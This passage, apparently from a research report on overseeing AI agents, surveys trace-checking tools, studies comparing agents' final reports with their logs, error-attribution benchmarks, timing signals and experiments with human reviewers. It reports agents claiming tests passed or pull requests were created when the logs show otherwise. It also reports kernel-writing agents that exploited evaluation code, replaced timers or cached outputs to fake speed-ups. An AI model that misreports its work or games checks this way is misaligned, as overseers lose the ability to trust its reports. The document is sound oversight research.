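*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for AI agents. The tool, from Microsoft Research, checks a run one step at a time against a set of rules. Each rule has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies at that step, and an assertion, which the run so far must satisfy. When a rule applies and its assertion fails, AgentRx records the step, the rule and the evidence.

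Here are four invented rules of this kind and their results on the example run:

| Rule | Where it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before deleting a volume, look up who uses it | Step 4 | Violated, because steps 1 to 3 include no look-up |
| Send data only to company sites | Step 6 | Violated, because the site is outside the company |
| Before the final report, run the tests on the changed server | Step 8 | Satisfied by step 5 |
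| Before restarting the server, warn the team | Nowhere | Skipped |

The results would be the same if the deletion had taken an hour and the tests a second.

Checking each rule requires different data. The step names and order recorded under OpenTelemetry's default settings are enough to show that the agent never did a look-up. Checking whether an agent looked up one volume and deleted another also requires the arguments, and checking the rule about company sites requires one argument, the destination.

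AgentRx uses a language model to write the rules. The model writes some of them from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others as the run unfolds. In one case, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that counted the options in the tool's response, and the count didn't match the agent's number.

Another model then uses the recorded violations to look for the step where the run first failed beyond recovery. The violations raised its success rate from 29.9% to 42.7% on customer-service tasks with a written policy, but only from 32.6% to 34.1% on web and file tasks without one. This is consistent with a written policy giving the software more to compare a run with, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

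Violations can also mislead. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that assumption. The clearest violation came much later, at step 51, when a safety filter blocked the agent, and AgentRx attributed the failure to the filter. Barke and colleagues therefore let the judging model overrule the violations.

A run can also satisfy a rule with a worthless check. Zhao and colleagues found that in 28% of failed runs, once recovery was no longer possible, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that couldn't change the outcome. These checks would satisfy a rule that required only a checking step. The rule for the example run should therefore require a look-up whose result names staging as the volume's only user.

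### Agent ATO: a timeline without durations

A display that gives each kind of step its own row can make some skipped checks easier to see. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) presents a viewer with this layout for Pi, a coding agent.

The viewer splits a run into turns, each consisting of one response from the model and the tool calls it triggers. It draws each turn as a small rectangle, in order from left to right. Width doesn't represent time, so a test suite that takes an hour doesn't crowd out a quick edit. Fixed rules then give each turn one or more tags, based on its commands and tool names:

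| Tag | Colour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Blue | `ls`, `find`, `rg` |
| Reading | Green | `cat`, `read`, `git diff` |
| Writing | Red | `edit`, `write`, `rm` |
| Execution | Yellow | Tests, builds, scripts |

The top row shows the whole run. Each of the four rows below highlights one tag and leaves the other turns grey, so users can still see what came before and after. A turn with several tags gets a blend of their colours. Hovering over a turn shows a label such as `npm test` and highlights other turns with the same label. Clicking a turn opens its details. Users can select a stretch of turns and search for the same pattern elsewhere in the run.

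Kawamoto and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each of two real bugs. The first was in Immich, a photo application, where an album reverted to an outdated order after the user opened a picture. They compared two attempts that took a similar approach to fixing it. In one, turns in the execution row repeatedly followed turns in the writing row, and the labels showed that these execution turns were tests. In the other, the agent made several edits and never tested them.

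A reviewer couldn't have learned this from the final code. A waterfall contains the same information, but its reader would have to pick out the test commands from all the others.

In the careful attempt, the agent also took several turns to get from its first edit to its first test, but it ran later tests immediately after its edits. Kawamoto and colleagues think the agent first had to find out how to run a relevant test. They suggest instructing agents to identify a test early and run it after each edit.

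The second bug was in Metabase, a data-analysis program, where a settings panel scrolled when it shouldn't have. This time the researchers compared two attempts that both used many tokens. A graph below the timeline separates the tokens the model wrote from the tokens the tools returned. In one attempt, the largest spike came from a long stretch of reasoning in which the model kept reconsidering different fixes. In the other, the largest spikes came from reading big files. The two runs would look alike if the graph showed only total tokens, but the first calls for more decisive reasoning and the second for reading smaller parts of files. The spikes show where each run used the most tokens, but they don't establish that the agent made a mistake.

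The evidence covers one agent, two tasks and a few selected runs, and nobody has yet measured how accurate the tags are. Kawamoto and colleagues didn't assess whether the attempts fixed the bugs, so the comparison can't show that the tested edits were better. They also haven't studied whether the display helps people.

The viewer would have difficulty with the example run. A single model response triggered the deletion, the tests and the post, so the viewer would draw all three as one rectangle. If its rules recognised the tools, it would tag the listing as discovery, and the run would appear to follow a sensible pattern of exploring before changing anything. The tags can show that an agent looked at something before acting, but not whether it looked at the right thing.

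### What agents' reports leave out

An agent's final report is another source of expectations. If it states that all the tests passed, the trace should contain a test run.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in a public collection of 5,851 sessions, in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects. They calculated how much each report left out:

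omission = 1 − (actions the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so a typical report covered about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the kinds of actions in a session from the report alone scored 0.202 out of a perfect 1.

A report has to leave out most actions, because a full list would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made only four claims, so a report could easily omit the one action that a reviewer cares about. About 0.3% of the logged actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. These figures don't show whether reports mention such actions more or less often than others.

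Some reports also contained claims that the logs didn't support. One was "All tests pass", after a session in which the agent had searched through test files but never run a test. Another was that the agent had created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), although the log contained no command that would create one.

The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the logs for only 36. They drew the 99 from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the share of all claims that are supported is probably different. A language model that checked the same 99 accepted 66, which suggests that automated checkers can accept too many claims.

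On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had planned. The further a session departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. The comparison used six broad types of action, so it doesn't prove that reports described particular steps that never happened. It is still a reason not to assume that an agent completed a planned look-up just because its report suggests it did.

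A report that leaves out many of the agent's actions is also a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

### False inferences in normal-looking spans

The inference in the example run took 9 seconds and returned no error. Sound reasoning about the same list could have taken as long and would also have returned no error.

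*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a group of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that put *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent wrongly put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten, so it counted five shared films instead of six, and step 19 repeated the wrong total. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to compare the text of step 16 with the table from step 12.

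An agent's mistake can go many steps without producing a visible error. In one run that Zhao and colleagues studied, a command to move into a project's folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program couldn't find a project there, so a reviewer who jumped to that message would start 21 steps after the mistake.

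That gap was unusually wide, but delays between an error and its first visible sign were common. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks, from seven models and three agent frameworks. The median length of a failed run was 27 steps. The median position of the decisive error was step 7, the point beyond recovery was about step 12, and the first outward sign of failure was about step 16. The distances grow in longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the median distance from the original error to the end of the run is between 24 and 186 steps, depending on the source of the runs.

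Error messages can also point to problems that didn't matter, because agents often recover by retrying or taking another route, as *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) notes. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

A reviewer who reads the record of a failed run can often find evidence of the error from before the run failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. They never mentioned it in 41, and in another 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, a checking agent noted that some distances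 were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

So the evidence against a false inference is often in another span, where a person could find it. These figures need some caution because a language model made all the annotations and no one has checked a sample against human judgement. Some runs had human labels for the decisive step, and in 59% of those the model's choice of origin was within one step of the label. The study also contains almost no consequential actions, since the agents changed nothing outside their own workspace in 92 of the 95 runs.

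### Error types in annotated runs

Several other research groups have collected runs and marked the errors in them. The collections differ in which errors they count:

- **TRAIL.** Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four annotators mark every error in 148 OpenTelemetry traces of research and programming tasks. They found 841 errors, in 575 of the 1,987 spans.
- **Who&When.** Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs by groups of agents. Three experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the agent responsible for it. The work took them 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the answers.
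- **AgentRx.** Annotators marked the first failure from which the agent didn't recover and put it in one of nine categories. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced the collection with 115 failed runs, and it has since grown to 170.

In TRAIL, badly formatted output and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors. Many are trivial, such as one where the agent printed the first 20 characters of a folder listing when it meant to print the first 20 entries. The number of errors in a trace is therefore a poor measure of whether the agent's decisions were sound.

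The collections that mark only the decisive error are more useful for that. In AgentRx, the most common category is misreading what a tool returned (about 31% of runs), followed by failing to follow instructions or the agreed plan (about 24%). Zhao and colleagues found that 30.7% of decisive errors came from acting on an unverified assumption, 24.0% from missing knowledge and 14.9% from neglecting a stated requirement. Wang and colleagues, who sorted errors differently, found that 42% of the original faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabrications, such as a result for a search the agent never did.

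The exact shares depend on the tasks and definitions, but in all three sets the agents often misused the information they needed or failed to get it when they could have. The agent in the example run made this kind of error when it treated a volume's presence on a list as proof of who owned it.

Zhao and colleagues attributed only 3.7% of decisive errors to acting before basic verification. But unverified assumptions often involve skipped checks too, and the two categories together account for 34.4% of decisive errors.

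The shares of decisive errors and original faults come only from runs that failed at the task, so they probably undercount the errors that matter most for oversight. They would leave out the example run if a grader judged it only by its result and counted it as a success.

### How well models find the faulty step

Reading runs takes people a long time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested several methods on Who&When. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

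Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models by asking them directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best result on the shorter runs (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the longer ones (39.3%).

Accuracy depends on the method as well as the model. Deng and colleagues had a model map which steps used the results of earlier steps, then trace suspicious steps backwards and forwards. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 runs with this method, compared with 17.9% when it read each run in one pass.

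Scores are higher on a later test, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) describes the test's 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the inserted error 80.3% of the time, and reading the run in one go found it 69.7% of the time. An inserted error may be easier to find because the rest of the run was sound, whereas naturally failed runs often contain several mistakes.

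Some of the remaining misses on the original Who&When may come from errors in its answer key. Wang and colleagues found that 25 of its 58 longer runs ended after a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these, the key lists a different agent as responsible.

On TRAIL, a model has to name both the faulty span and the type of error. In 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on research tasks and 5.0% on programming tasks. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read a whole trace at once. The same model scored 61.6% and 63.8% as part of the researchers' system, which judges each span separately and also checks the whole run. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software,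 so they have an interest in the result.

It's also unclear how many errors Madvil and colleagues' system misses. They define the score as the share of reported errors that match the annotations, so a cautious system could score well by reporting only a few. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines the same measure as the share of annotated errors that a system finds, which is what a reviewer would want to know.

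The test most like reading a waterfall gave the worst results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o received the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces. It came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of the traces and never found the exact step. Always guessing the middle of the run would have been right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the programming traces. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better with the same data. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concluded that no fixed guess about the error's position works on its own set of long runs, and that a judge has to read the run.

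### When the reasoning isn't written down

A reviewer can read an agent's reasoning only if the model wrote it and the software kept it. Of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 670 contained separate reasoning text. That text had a median length of 40 characters, so it was probably a summary of the reasoning.

Better logging would help when the software discards the model's reasoning text, but not when the model never writes it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

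A reviewer can still compare what the agent had read with what it did, and this is enough to show that the deletion in the example run lacked support. The comparison helps less when the evidence could have supported several choices, because only the reasoning would show which facts the agent relied on.

### Which signals could reveal which errors

The table sorts the nine AgentRx categories and three other types of error by the least information that could reveal them. The shares are approximate and cover all 170 runs.

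| Error | Share in AgentRx | What could reveal it |
|---|---:|---|
| Service or connection failure | 5% | Status, and sometimes duration if a call timed out |
| Block by a safety policy or access limit | 6% | Status, if the software records the refusal as an error |
| Invalid tool call | 1% | Status, if the tool rejects the call |
| Repeated calls without progress | No separate category | Duration or order |
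| Skipped check | No separate category | Order, with a list of required steps |
| Report of a step that never happened | No separate category | Names of the steps, compared with the report |
| Failure to follow instructions or the plan | 24% | Content, or order if the instruction required a particular step |
| Invented information | 10% | Content, or a missing step if the agent claimed to have looked something up |
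| Misread tool output | 31% | Content |
| Plan that doesn't match the user's goal | 8% | Content |
| Request with too little information | 12% | Content |
| Request that no tool supports | 4% | Content, including the list of tools |

Only the first three rows would normally produce an error marker, and together they cover about 11% of the AgentRx runs. Zhao and colleagues found a similar figure for coding agents, where 8.8% of decisive errors came from obstacles in the environment.

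Duration could help a reviewer find even fewer of these errors. A reviewer who knew the required steps could find some of the others from the order of the steps alone, including the missing look-up in the example run. To find errors in the largest category, misread tool output, the reviewer would have to read both the output and how the agent interpreted it.

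## What slowness and cost do reveal about bad decisions

Long and expensive stretches of a run often show that an agent was stuck, and stuck agents sometimes do things they shouldn't. The PocketOS deletion and the cryptocurrency payment both happened after the agent hit an obstacle. In such runs, a reviewer may notice the long struggle first and then find the bad decision near it, even if the decision took only a few seconds.

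This is the best argument for using time-based views in oversight. Its strength depends on how reliably slowness and cost accompany bad decisions.

### Patterns to look for

| Pattern | How it looks in a waterfall | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | Many rows with the same name and similar widths | The agent is waiting for a job to finish |
| Retries after an error | A bar with an error marker, then the same name again | A brief network fault |
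| Back-and-forth without progress | Two or three names alternating down the screen | The agent edits and tests in turn |
| Sudden growth in tokens | A jump in the printed token count, sometimes with a longer model bar | The agent opened a large file it needed |
| A check that finished too fast | A bar much narrower than usual for that step | The tool reused a valid earlier result |

The best evidence concerns repeated calls. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and result. In one run, an agent counting clusters of servers searched for the next unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

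Chen and colleagues tested six models on coding problems to be solved through tool calls, with software that summarised the history when it grew long. On average, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. They compared runs by the same model but not on the same task, so harder tasks may explain part of the gap.

They also trained models to avoid loops, which gives some idea of whether loops cause failure. The share of tasks on which the small model Qwen3-8B looped fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and it took about a third as many steps, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For that model, looping seems to have been mostly a symptom of not knowing how to do the task. The larger Qwen3-32B did improve, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Even when loops don't cause failure, they can help a reviewer find runs that went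 wrong, but agents also waste calls in runs that go well. In *CARE-PO* (2026), an AI judge classed 61% of one small model's calls as removable, and some runs with wasted calls still reached the right answer.

Loops are easy to see in a waterfall. Suppose the agent in the example run had listed the volumes 20 more times, with three seconds of model time before each listing. The extra steps would add 76 seconds and take up more than a quarter of the screen. The bars alone wouldn't show that the calls had identical arguments. A coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) computes a short fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments, and warns the model if the same fingerprint appears three times in the last 20 calls. A tracing tool could store such a fingerprint on each span and mark repeats without recording the arguments.

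Retries are weaker evidence of a bad decision. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined 22 models that had each attempted 108 tasks three times. After an error, agents called the same tool again about 47% of the time, whether or not the run went on to succeed. Endless retries can also be the fault of the surrounding software. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found 68 places in 47 agent projects where a step could repeat without a firm limit. In one, the program kept requesting a plan from the model until it could parse the answer. A reviewer would see an unbroken column of model calls, and should attribute it to the programmer's failure to set a firm limit.

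Back-and-forth between tools is harder to judge because good work can alternate too. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) describes the bad version as an agent that keeps cycling between the same tools without changing its plan. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two agents working on the same one-line bug. One, using Claude 4 Sonnet, took 37 actions, in which it reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times. The other, using the older GPT-4, took 36 actions, caused 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. The two waterfalls would have almost the same number of rows, but a reviewer could tell the runs apart from the row names, and from the error markers if the editing tool reported syntax errors as failures.

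Token counts normally rise during a run because the software usually sends the whole history back to the model at every step, so later calls cost more even if nothing is wrong. A sudden jump is more informative, though Kawamoto and colleagues' examples showed that high token use need not mean an error. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent attempted the same problem several times, it returned to view and edit the same files much more often in the most expensive attempts.

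A sudden drop can also matter, because the software may have replaced the history with a summary at that point. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of Qwen3-8B's latest call, the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. A summary could also omit a restriction the user had set, so the steps just after a drop are worth checking.

### Checks that finish too fast

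If the tests in the example run had finished in 0.4 seconds instead of 150, and the agent had still reported that they passed, something would probably be wrong. Perhaps the command found no tests to run. In the waterfall, the bar would be less than 8 pixels wide, and the whole run would last only 51.5 seconds. To notice the problem, a reviewer would need to know how long the tests usually take, which a plain waterfall doesn't show. TraVista's small histograms of past durations would make the difference obvious.

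The best-documented cases of this come from agents that write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agent tries to make a kernel faster, and a test program checks the kernel's output and measures its speed. In February 2025, Sakana AI reported that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median of 1.52 times and sometimes by 50 times or more. Outside analysts couldn't verify the gains. The company then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels that passed a standard benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

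In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the reported speed-up sometimes exceeded 1,000 times, which the researchers considered implausible. The kernel was saving its first output and returning it on later rounds, but it still passed the correctness checks.

Sometimes it is possible to calculate how fast is too fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* does this for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip:

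1. The multiplication needs about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
2. The chip has to move about 96 megabytes of data at no more than 3.35 terabytes a second, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.
3. The larger figure is the limit, so a kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds can't have done the work as specified.

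A step that took less than the minimum possible time is much stronger evidence of a problem than a slow step, which might have many causes. The too-fast step either didn't do the work or has a wrong time in the record.

Measured times can be wrong. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of agents' kernels as exploits, including 134 that replaced the timing function and 100 that did their work where the timer wasn't measuring. Another 259 used less precise arithmetic than the task required, which would produce a less suspicious speed-up. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 kernels exploited a gap in the timing, producing an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times.

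The same thing can happen in an agent's trace for an innocent reason. If a tool starts the tests in the background and returns immediately, its span might last a fifth of a second while the tests run for minutes. So a reviewer who sees a very short test bar should open the step and read the output before faulting the agent.

Few steps in an agent's run have a minimum time that we can calculate, but token counts can sometimes show that the agent didn't do what it claims. If an agent says it has read a 40,000-token contract, and the inputs to all its model calls add up to 6,000 tokens, it can't have read the whole contract. Similarly, if the trace shows that an engineer approved a 2,000-line change three seconds after receiving it, the engineer hasn't read it.

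### Do failed runs take longer?

Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so long runs would fail more often even if their length were unrelated to how well the agent was working. Studies that don't control for difficulty can't show whether long runs fail more because the tasks are harder or because the agent is working badly.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared the lengths of successful and failed runs by three coding agents, without such a control. Mehtiyev and Assunção did the same for 19 agents on 500 real software bugs, then compared different agents on the same bug. The strictest method is to have one model attempt the same task several times. Bai and colleagues did this with eight models and ranked each model's four attempts at a problem by cost. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh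 and colleagues used ten attempts per task to test whether a run's length early on predicted failure.

| Study | Held fixed | Difficulty controlled for? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* | Agent | No | Failed runs had 12.6% to 82.5% more steps |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | Agent | No | Failed runs had 14.0% to 111.9% more steps |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | Task | Yes | Failed runs were shorter, with 39.6 steps on average against 44.0 |
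| Bai and colleagues | Model and task | Yes | Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the next, then levelled off |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Model and task | Yes | Length after 1 to 10 turns was no better than chance |

The reversal in Mehtiyev and Assunção's results probably reflects differences between agents. Agents that waited longer before their first edit and spent more of the run testing tended to fix more bugs. Reading and testing take steps, so a longer run can be a sign of care.

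When the model and the task are both fixed, a run's early length barely predicts failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it would rank a failed run as riskier than a successful run of the same task, so guessing would score 0.5. Early length scored 0.502 to 0.503. Reviewers usually see the whole run, which helps somewhat. A predictor that used message lengths, error words, repetition and other features scored 0.656 on complete runs in the same collection, and 0.587 in another that covered ten kinds of work. In the second collection, it scored 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, visible struggling will become a poorer sign of failure as agents improve.

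Run length can help a reviewer choose which runs to open, even if it only indicates that the task was hard. If agents make more bad decisions on hard tasks, a reviewer who opens long runs will find more of them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two bugs, one that an agent fixed in nine of ten attempts and another that it fixed in only one of ten. A reviewer who knows those rates can choose to look at the second bug, but can't tell from them which of its ten runs went wrong.

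None of these results can be applied directly to a waterfall, for two reasons. The studies counted steps, turns or tokens, whereas the width of a waterfall bar shows seconds. They also measured whether the agent completed its task, not whether its decisions were sound.

### Screening a thousand runs

Suppose a team has 1,000 runs, 20 of which contain an unsound decision, and a reviewer has time to open 50. The reviewer picks the slowest 50 and finds eight of the 20. These numbers are invented, and given the studies above, the reviewer would probably find fewer than eight.

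| Group | Runs | With an unsound decision | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All runs | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Slowest 50, opened | 50 | 8 | 16.0% |
| The rest, unopened | 950 | 12 | 1.3% |
| A random 50, on average | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |

The reviewer has found eight times as many unsound decisions as someone choosing runs at random would be expected to find. But 12 of the 20 unsound decisions are still in the unopened runs, where the rate has fallen only from 2% to 1.3%. That drop is far too small to justify calling those runs safe.

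The 12 are also unlikely to resemble the eight. The reviewer will mostly have found agents that looped, retried or struggled with an obstacle, because these behaviors make a run slow. An agent that guesses, skips a check and succeeds immediately will finish early. The example run would not have been close to the slowest 50 without its tests.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) sorts web agents' failures into 16 categories. Some, such as navigation loops and repeated searches, use up time, but others, such as premature answers and unsupported guesses, can shorten a run. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, one agent had a failed run of only 11 steps, while its shortest successful run on the same set of bugs took 28. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs of 40 to 100 steps. Even at that length, seven showed no explicit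 sign of failure after the first edit. In most of those seven, the agent submitted a fix that didn't work.

A real review system has the same weakness, although it doesn't use time. *EviSearch* (2026) has two AI agents extract clinical-trial results into a table, and sends people the cells where the agents disagree. Those cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Checking them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for checking the same number at random. When both agents missed a result, they didn't disagree, so the cell wasn't sent for review. To reach 98.0%, people also had to check the cells that both agents had left empty, which meant reading 63.4% of the table.

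Opening only slow runs can also mislead a team about its progress. Suppose the team fixes whatever caused the eight cases it found. In the next 1,000 runs, the slowest 50 might contain no unsound decisions. The team might then conclude that it had solved the problem, even though the agent still made a dozen quick unsound decisions in the other 950 runs.

Reviewers can therefore reasonably use timing to choose some of the runs to open, but not to clear the others. They should choose part of the sample without regard to duration. Random choice is the simplest way, though inefficient when bad decisions are this rare. Opening another 50 of the 950 remaining runs at random would give a 48% chance of finding any of the 12. Selecting runs by what the agent did, such as deleting something or sending data outside the company, would probably find more of them.

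## What people catch when they review agent runs

No published experiment seems to have measured whether people find more bad decisions with a waterfall or flame graph than with another display. But researchers have tested how well people review runs with flowcharts, checklists, summaries and plain logs, and whether they notice faults in an agent's code when the code passes its tests. Reviewers often missed errors, and a common reason was that the agent's work looked reasonable.

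Outside experiments, many people don't read runs closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise AI assistants, found that 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Several of the study's interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much or it took too long. Participants in the experiments below knew they were expected to judge the agent's work, so reviewers in ordinary jobs may catch less.

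### Finding a wrong ticket price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Participants could watch the browser live, read a description of each action and open screenshots. The answer was still wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts.

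The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the affected participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

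The agent that estimated the price, like the one in the example run, filled a gap with a plausible guess and continued without raising an error.

Another participant asked for a pizza and extras. The log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error. Someone else noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

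For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. Participants used these summaries to judge whether the agent's answers were correct, and could also open the full trace. Eight of the participants had taken part in the first study.

| Summary | What it showed | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | The main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 391 |
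| Citations | A written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | Requirements for the answer, and assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 525 |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each summary came with its own tasks, so part of the difference may be because some tasks were easier. People also spent about a third longer with the specification, and the extra time may have helped them find errors.

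The flowchart is the most like a waterfall, because both show which steps the agent took and in what order. Its poor result suggests that seeing the steps in order isn't enough to reveal a mistake inside one of them. A waterfall might have scored differently, because the flowchart had no durations and a researcher had already picked out the important steps.

A specification for the example run might list "the volume belongs to staging" as an assumption, which would show the reviewer the faulty inference. But the researchers based their summaries on the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, they marked the requirement as met. A summary made this way could wrongly mark "confirm that the volume belongs to staging" as met.

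### Faster reviews, but no more errors found

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

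The researchers measured the effect of the new display with Hedges' g, which compares a difference in averages with how much individual results vary:

g = (average with the new display − average with the ordinary trace) ÷ typical spread of the results

They also applied a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | g |
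|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The 41-second saving applies only to errors that people found. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The interval for the rise in confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

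The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they didn't find more errors.

The new display seems to have helped people find some errors sooner, but it didn't help them find more, and they were more confident when they missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the prominent green ticks contributed to this. A company that judged such a display only by its reviewers' speed and confidence would consider it a success.

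Participants often checked what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. They also had trouble judging whether the agent had searched thoroughly, and one said they could check particular facts but not completeness. A reviewer of the example run would have the same trouble with the missing look-up.

### When the tests pass

The wrong answers in those studies had no error marker. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what happens when there is also a positive sign that the work is right. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and each round included:

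- code that was correct
- code with a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks
- code with a visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem

The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the agent had to add up customers' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

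Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and in 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their solutions had performed. Success rates also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

Participants left 43 silent defects unfixed across both rounds. In 34 of those cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on tasks with silent defects hardly changed after they saw their first-round results, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

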